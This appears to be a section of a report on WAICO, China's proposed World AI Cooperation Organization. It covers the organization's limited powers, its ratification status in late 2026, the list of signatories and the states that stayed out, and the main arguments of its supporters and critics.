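The clearest duty Magliveras describes is that members must pay their contributions. Under the six functions in Article 3, WAICO is to build, encourage, coordinate and promote. None of them authorizes it to inspect a data centre, demand information about a model, order a developer to stop or penalize a state. Neither SESEC's account of the Agreement nor the foreign ministry's summary mentions any such power.

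Magliveras writes that WAICO might produce "hard law", meaning rules that states are legally obliged to follow, by issuing binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty. But he does not point to an article that would let the Council impose them. International organizations have the powers their members give them, and a mandate to "align and coordinate" rules is a weak basis for ordering a state to change its own. Binding rules on AI would most likely need an amendment, a second treaty or each government's separate consent. With such consent, an organization can even carry out inspections inside a country, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites under its agreements with individual states.

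Four days after Li's speech, Xu (2025), a Beijing-based commentator, described WAICO in a CGTN opinion article as though much of its design already existed, including an equity adjustment mechanism and a rapid response unit. Neither feature appears in Magliveras's or SESEC's account of the Agreement. The graduated contributions do a little for equity between rich and poor members, and the Council could set up a response unit under its power to create subsidiary bodies. For now, the two features are options for the Council rather than parts of the treaty.

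WAICO can be useful even without coercive powers. Governments often adopt shared technical standards voluntarily because their companies want to sell abroad, and training or cheap equipment can change what a country does with AI more than a rule would. But the lack of coercive powers limits what WAICO can do about the most serious dangers. If a member state or one of its companies built a system that others considered unsafe, the Council could discuss it and recommend a response, but would have no evident right to see the system or stop its use.

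### WAICO in December 2026

WAICO is not yet legally established, although several reports from July describe it as established and Chinese officials and much of the press call the signatories "founding members". Signing shows that a government supports a treaty and intends to be bound later, but only ratification binds it. Under Article 15, the Agreement enters into force after three ratifications. Until then, WAICO has no members in the full legal sense and no Council that can take decisions.

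The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, voted to approve the Agreement on 6 November 2026. The committee's one-sentence decision does not mention the last step, in which a government normally deposits a formal document of ratification with the keeper of the treaty. Three days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that China had been the first to approve the Agreement and that 38 countries were founding members, according to Xinhua. He still spoke of a "preparatory process" and said China would work to get the organization running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. A commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily on 15 November also described ongoing preparations, and praised China for approving the treaty in less than four months.

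The Agreement was therefore not in force in early November. It could have taken effect since then only if at least two more states ratified it within a few weeks, which is possible but unlikely given how long most governments take. SESEC reported in the summer that WAICO was still settling its leadership. Guo did not name a head of the Secretariat or give a date for a first Council session, and the Council cannot formally meet before the treaty takes effect.

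The low threshold will let WAICO start soon after two other governments follow China. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, an earlier Chinese proposal, needed ten ratifications from states that together held at least half of its initial capital. Magliveras worries that an organization with only three members would be "transformed into a bilateral arrangement", because two of them could decide everything. On the corrected arithmetic, both would normally have to agree, and one could decide alone only if the other abstained, but his concern about so small a body is still reasonable. The first members will be able to elect a chairperson and adopt the financial regulations, scale of contributions and rules of procedure. Signatories that ratify later could change those choices only by consensus or a two-thirds vote, so they may find that China and two partners have already settled how the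 organization works.

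## Who joined, who stayed out and what critics say

Li's proposal attracted interest in its first year but no public commitments. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which summarises Reuters, reports that no country had formally announced membership before the signing on 16 July 2026. More than 30 governments had sent representatives to Ma Zhaoxu's roundtable on the day of Li's speech. Of the five that Reuters named, Russia and South Africa signed a year later. Qatar, South Korea and Germany did not sign and have since joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative of December 2025 to secure the supply chains for chips and AI.

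Several people at WAIC in July 2025 called for international cooperation, but they did not necessarily support WAICO. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, backed an international consortium to deal with the risks of AI, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The article does not quote him on WAICO, but it reports that Ma said the new body would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines. That plan is closer to Hinton's idea than the Agreement that followed, which puts a platform for matching supply with demand first and has no function specific to risk. Someone who shares Hinton's aim could therefore reasonably think WAICO is the wrong tool for it.

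The United States published its own AI strategy three days before Li spoke and has not moved towards his position since. At the UN's dialogue on AI, a week before the signing, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good.

### The signatories

SESEC lists 37 signatories as of early August 2026 and counts Russia under Asia.

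| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
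| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The first column matches AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), which counts ten African and twelve Asian founders and lists Russia separately. The dates in the second column come from Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Brunei and Togo sent ministers to sign, and the other six signed through their embassies in Beijing. Xinhua's November report of 38 founding members does not name the newest member.

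SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. By ordinary population figures, their share of the world's people is closer to two-fifths, and China alone accounts for more than 40 per cent of that. The group is still substantial, with seven of the eleven ASEAN members and seven members of BRICS. It includes large democracies such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, as well as governments under heavy Western sanctions, such as those of Belarus and Iran.

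Each government's choice of signatory gives some idea of what it hopes to get from WAICO. Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and Kazakhstan sent its minister for AI. A photo caption in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) identifies Brazil's representative as Esther Dweck, the minister for management and innovation in public services. These ministers deal with industry and digital government, so their countries probably see WAICO mainly as a source of technology, training and investment. But this is an inference from job titles, and Pakistan and Laos sent their foreign ministers.

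Kazakhstan, Tanzania and Cameroon signed the Agreement but are still open to American partnerships and technology. Kazakhstan has also joined Pax Silica. Chinese companies built Tanzania's national fibre network with Chinese state loans, but Nkundwe Mwasaga, the head of the state's ICT commission, told the American news site Semafor that "America leads the pack" and that China was "just catching up". Mwasaga is developing a national AI model on which local start-ups can build with either country's technology. Cameroon is testing a small AI model for its civil servants on an IBM mainframe.

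WAICO's most prominent outside support came from António Guterres, who called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to China's state news agency. The remark is friendly but concerns only WAICO's origins. In it, he neither endorses the Agreement's rules nor says how WAICO and the UN should divide their work. As secretary-general, he also has reason to be polite about a body whose founders promise to support the UN.

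### The states that stayed out

No member of the European Union or the G7 group of rich democracies is on the list, although it includes Serbia and Georgia, which are candidates to join the EU. India is also absent. Many governments attended the Shanghai conference without signing. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations there.

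The United States has come closest to giving a reason for staying out. A State Department spokesperson told Semafor that Chinese AI diplomacy begins with "promises of partnership that give way to dependency on Chinese infrastructure" and leaves countries with inferior Chinese technical standards. The remark was about China's AI exports in general, but it also applies to an organization that matches buyers with suppliers and aligns standards. The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that AI was not the exclusive domain of any one major country.

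One can only guess at the others' reasons. The EU has a binding AI law and little to gain from a forum whose members may favour much looser regulation. Japan relies on the United States for its defence and belongs to both GPAI and Pax Silica. India also belongs to both, and it has long presented itself as a leader of the Global South, which would be awkward to do inside a Chinese-hosted organization.

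The absence of many developing countries matters more for WAICO's claim to represent them. Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico, Bangladesh and Argentina are all missing from the August list. If every signatory except Russia counts as a developing country, fewer than three in ten of the world's roughly 130 developing countries had signed by then. The Agreement was only weeks old, and more may sign, but it is too early to treat WAICO as representing developing countries as a group.

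### A map of AI institutions and three predictions

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, made the most systematic attempt to compare the organization with its rivals. Three of the five researchers are engineers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the team finished its draft in June 2026, a month before the signing. They used public documents to code 15 international AI instruments and institutions by who may join, how much formal structure each has, and which principles each emphasises.

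For the principles, they gave each body 0, 0.5 or 1 on several themes and combined five of them into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A high score means that a body stresses sovereignty and development, and a low one that it stresses rights and safety. A second scale, breadth, runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state. Seven of the 15 results show the pattern:

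| Body | Orientation | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 |
| 2023 Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| GPAI | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that only WAICO and the 2023 Initiative combine universal membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. Since the 2023 Initiative is a statement and not an organization, WAICO would be the first standing body to combine the two.

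That conclusion depends partly on how they built the scale. The index has three positive terms and two negative ones, so it runs from −2 to +3, and a body that gave full weight to all five themes would score +1. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, scores exactly +1, is open to all and has the top score for development. The researchers place it "near the center", but it is closer to the 2023 Initiative than to the UN dialogue. The gap that WAICO fills is therefore narrower than their map suggests. The index also subtracts safety from development as if the two were opposites. It can show that WAICO's founders talk more about access than about risk, but it would give similar scores to a body that took both seriously and one that took neither seriously, because the two terms partly cancel out.

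The Agreement has already made one result out of date. WAICO scored 1 out of 5 for formal structure, tied for the lowest in the set, because in June it had no charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules or defined membership beyond its general offer. The Agreement now provides for all five, though nobody has yet appointed the secretariat or set the budget.

The researchers also made three predictions, which the signatory list makes it possible to check:

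1. **Members will mostly be developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies.** This is correct. None of the 37 belongs to the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies that hosts GPAI. If 37 of the world's countries had signed at random, about seven would have been OECD members.
2. **The founding rules will not impose a political or values-based condition.** This is correct on paper, although the Council could still turn an applicant away for political reasons.
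3. **WAICO and GPAI will have few members in common.** Only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia appear on both lists, or three of 37. Malaysia has had an invitation to GPAI but does not appear among its full members, and the unnamed 38th signatory could add one more.

The third result is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPAI has only 28 member countries besides the EU. A random draw of 37 states would include about five of them, only slightly more than the actual three. The predictions were also fairly safe. When the researchers wrote, reports were already circulating about which regions the invited states came from, and Chinese officials had said for a year that WAICO would be open to all. Predicting how many states would sign, or whether India would be among them, would have been a harder test of the theory.

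Guey and colleagues think the most likely role for WAICO, among those they consider, is "a caucus with an address", a place where developing countries work out a common position and take it to larger forums. WAICO's supporters and critics could both accept that description, but they disagree about whose position it would be.

### The case from exclusion

Chinese officials argue that the countries with the least AI also have the least say over it. In Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun says global governance cannot become fairer unless the Global South gains capacity, and that developing countries need more "representation and voice". He adds that every country has a right to the basic capabilities for developing AI independently. The November commentary in Economic Daily says developing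 countries are seriously under-represented and the existing system is badly fragmented. Both statements came after the treaty, but the argument is older. In June, CGTN was already describing WAICO as an answer to the Global South's call to close the digital divide.

The coding by Guey and colleagues supports part of this. None of the eight Western or like-minded bodies in their sample makes the global gap in AI capability a central concern, and six score zero on it. Six of the other seven bodies get the highest score. The G7's code of conduct for AI developers has little for a health minister in Lesotho or Togo who wants help with computing power.

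The best reply is that developing countries already have forums open to them. Every state can take part in the UN's Global Dialogue, and GPAI's members include Argentina, Brazil, India, Mexico and Senegal. This answers the complaint about representation better than the complaint about capability, because the UN's new bodies have no chips or training places to offer. But WAICO's value to poor countries depends on what China and other members provide, and the Agreement does not fix an amount. Kyle Chan, an analyst quoted by Semafor, doubts that China's AI diplomacy has much substance so far.

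### A state-centred agenda at the UN

In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Basu (2026) argues that China used to spread its influence by exporting equipment and is now also trying to rewrite the rules to put state control ahead of individual liberties. Basu worries that WAICO would build a preliminary consensus among its members, which China would then use to coordinate positions at the UN.

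Basu's evidence comes from China's record elsewhere. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution that linked AI to development and national sovereignty. A "Group of Friends" of 80 countries and UN entities, co-chaired by China and Zambia, backed the resolution. Zambia has since signed the Agreement. Basu also cites the spread of internet shutdowns and content blocking in countries as different as Iran and India, but concedes that domestic politics explains most of it.

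Basu wrote in May 2026, two months before the treaty, that developing countries had not backed the new institutions Beijing proposed. That claim is now out of date, because about 35 of them signed the treaty within eleven weeks of the essay's publication. Basu's larger point, that these countries are unlikely to adopt China's whole view of technology, has held up better. A government can sign a treaty about training and standards without wanting China's censorship, and the hedging in Tanzania and Cameroon fits Basu's picture of countries that take what is useful from several powers.

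A defender of WAICO could answer that agreeing on a position before a UN vote is ordinary diplomacy, which the EU practices constantly. The 38 signatories also make up only a fifth of the UN's 193 members, and China has just one of their votes. The objection therefore has to rest on the content of WAICO's positions, and it has not taken any yet. For now, Basu's fear is a reasonable extrapolation from Chinese policy. It would have direct support if members agreed in Shanghai to vote together at the UN against language on privacy or free expression, and then began to do so.

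### Technological dependence

Cronin and Lai of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, worry more about dependence on Chinese technology than about votes. In *How the US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, written in late July 2026 after the signing, they argue that China now exports a complete set of AI technology, from chips and cloud services to models, standards and training. Each layer a country adopts, they say, makes it harder to leave, and Beijing could then turn that commercial dependence into political leverage. They see WAICO as the diplomatic centre of this effort.

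Their examples involve Chinese companies. In Indonesia, Alibaba and JD.com have invested in the largest online marketplaces, and Huawei dominates the 5G network on which AI services could run. They also discuss the port of Chancay in Peru, where the Chinese state shipping company COSCO holds a controlling stake. These cases show that dependence on Chinese suppliers is possible, but not that WAICO causes it, since the Indonesian investments predate the organization and Peru is not on the list of signatories. Singapore is not on the list either, yet Semafor names it among the places that seem comfortable using Chinese AI for their own models, while Cameroon signed and uses IBM.

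Published accounts of the Agreement mention no article that obliges members to buy Chinese technology. But WAICO's matching platform might still steer governments towards Chinese companies, and its common standards might suit Chinese equipment so well that switching became expensive. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese standards in practice, and notes that most members have limited technical capabilities. A ministry without engineers cannot easily judge whether a proposed standard favours one supplier.

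The strongest reply to the "tech trap" argument is that a government can download an open Chinese model, run it on its own machines, change it and keep it, even if relations with Beijing sour. The China analyst Samm Sacks makes a similar point about censorship in Semafor, saying that users can alter a model's content restrictions because they have its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. But running or changing a model requires skill and hardware, and open models do not help with cloud services or telecoms networks, which the supplier still controls. Depending on American companies is also risky. Semafor reports that sudden US export controls on two Anthropic models in the summer of 2026 caused massive disruption for foreign companies and governments that used them.

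Cronin and Lai accept that criticism alone will not persuade anyone. They want Washington to offer partners a full package of chips, data centres, energy, training and finance, starting with Southeast Asia. The package would be much like China's offer, but they argue that partners should prefer it because American technology comes from private companies and a network of democratic allies. Some governments will find this argument about trust less convincing after the export controls.

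### Whether to engage

The journal Nature took a different position in a 2025 editorial, also published before the treaty. Its headline describes China as leading the world on AI governance and says other countries "must engage". Guey and colleagues cite both the editorial and Basu among works that raise the questions of who would pay for WAICO and who would decide, so its endorsement was not unconditional.

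The Agreement strengthens the case for engagement in one respect, because it lets each member state vote and gives China no veto. A European government could join and press for common safety tests, or ask the Council for observer status and avoid the dues. The objection is that a few well-known democracies would lend WAICO prestige long before they could change its agenda, and that officials with limited time might do more at the UN, where the members they want to persuade already sit. Observer status seems to be the option that requires the least commitment, since a government could watch how the Council treats its smaller members before deciding whether to apply.
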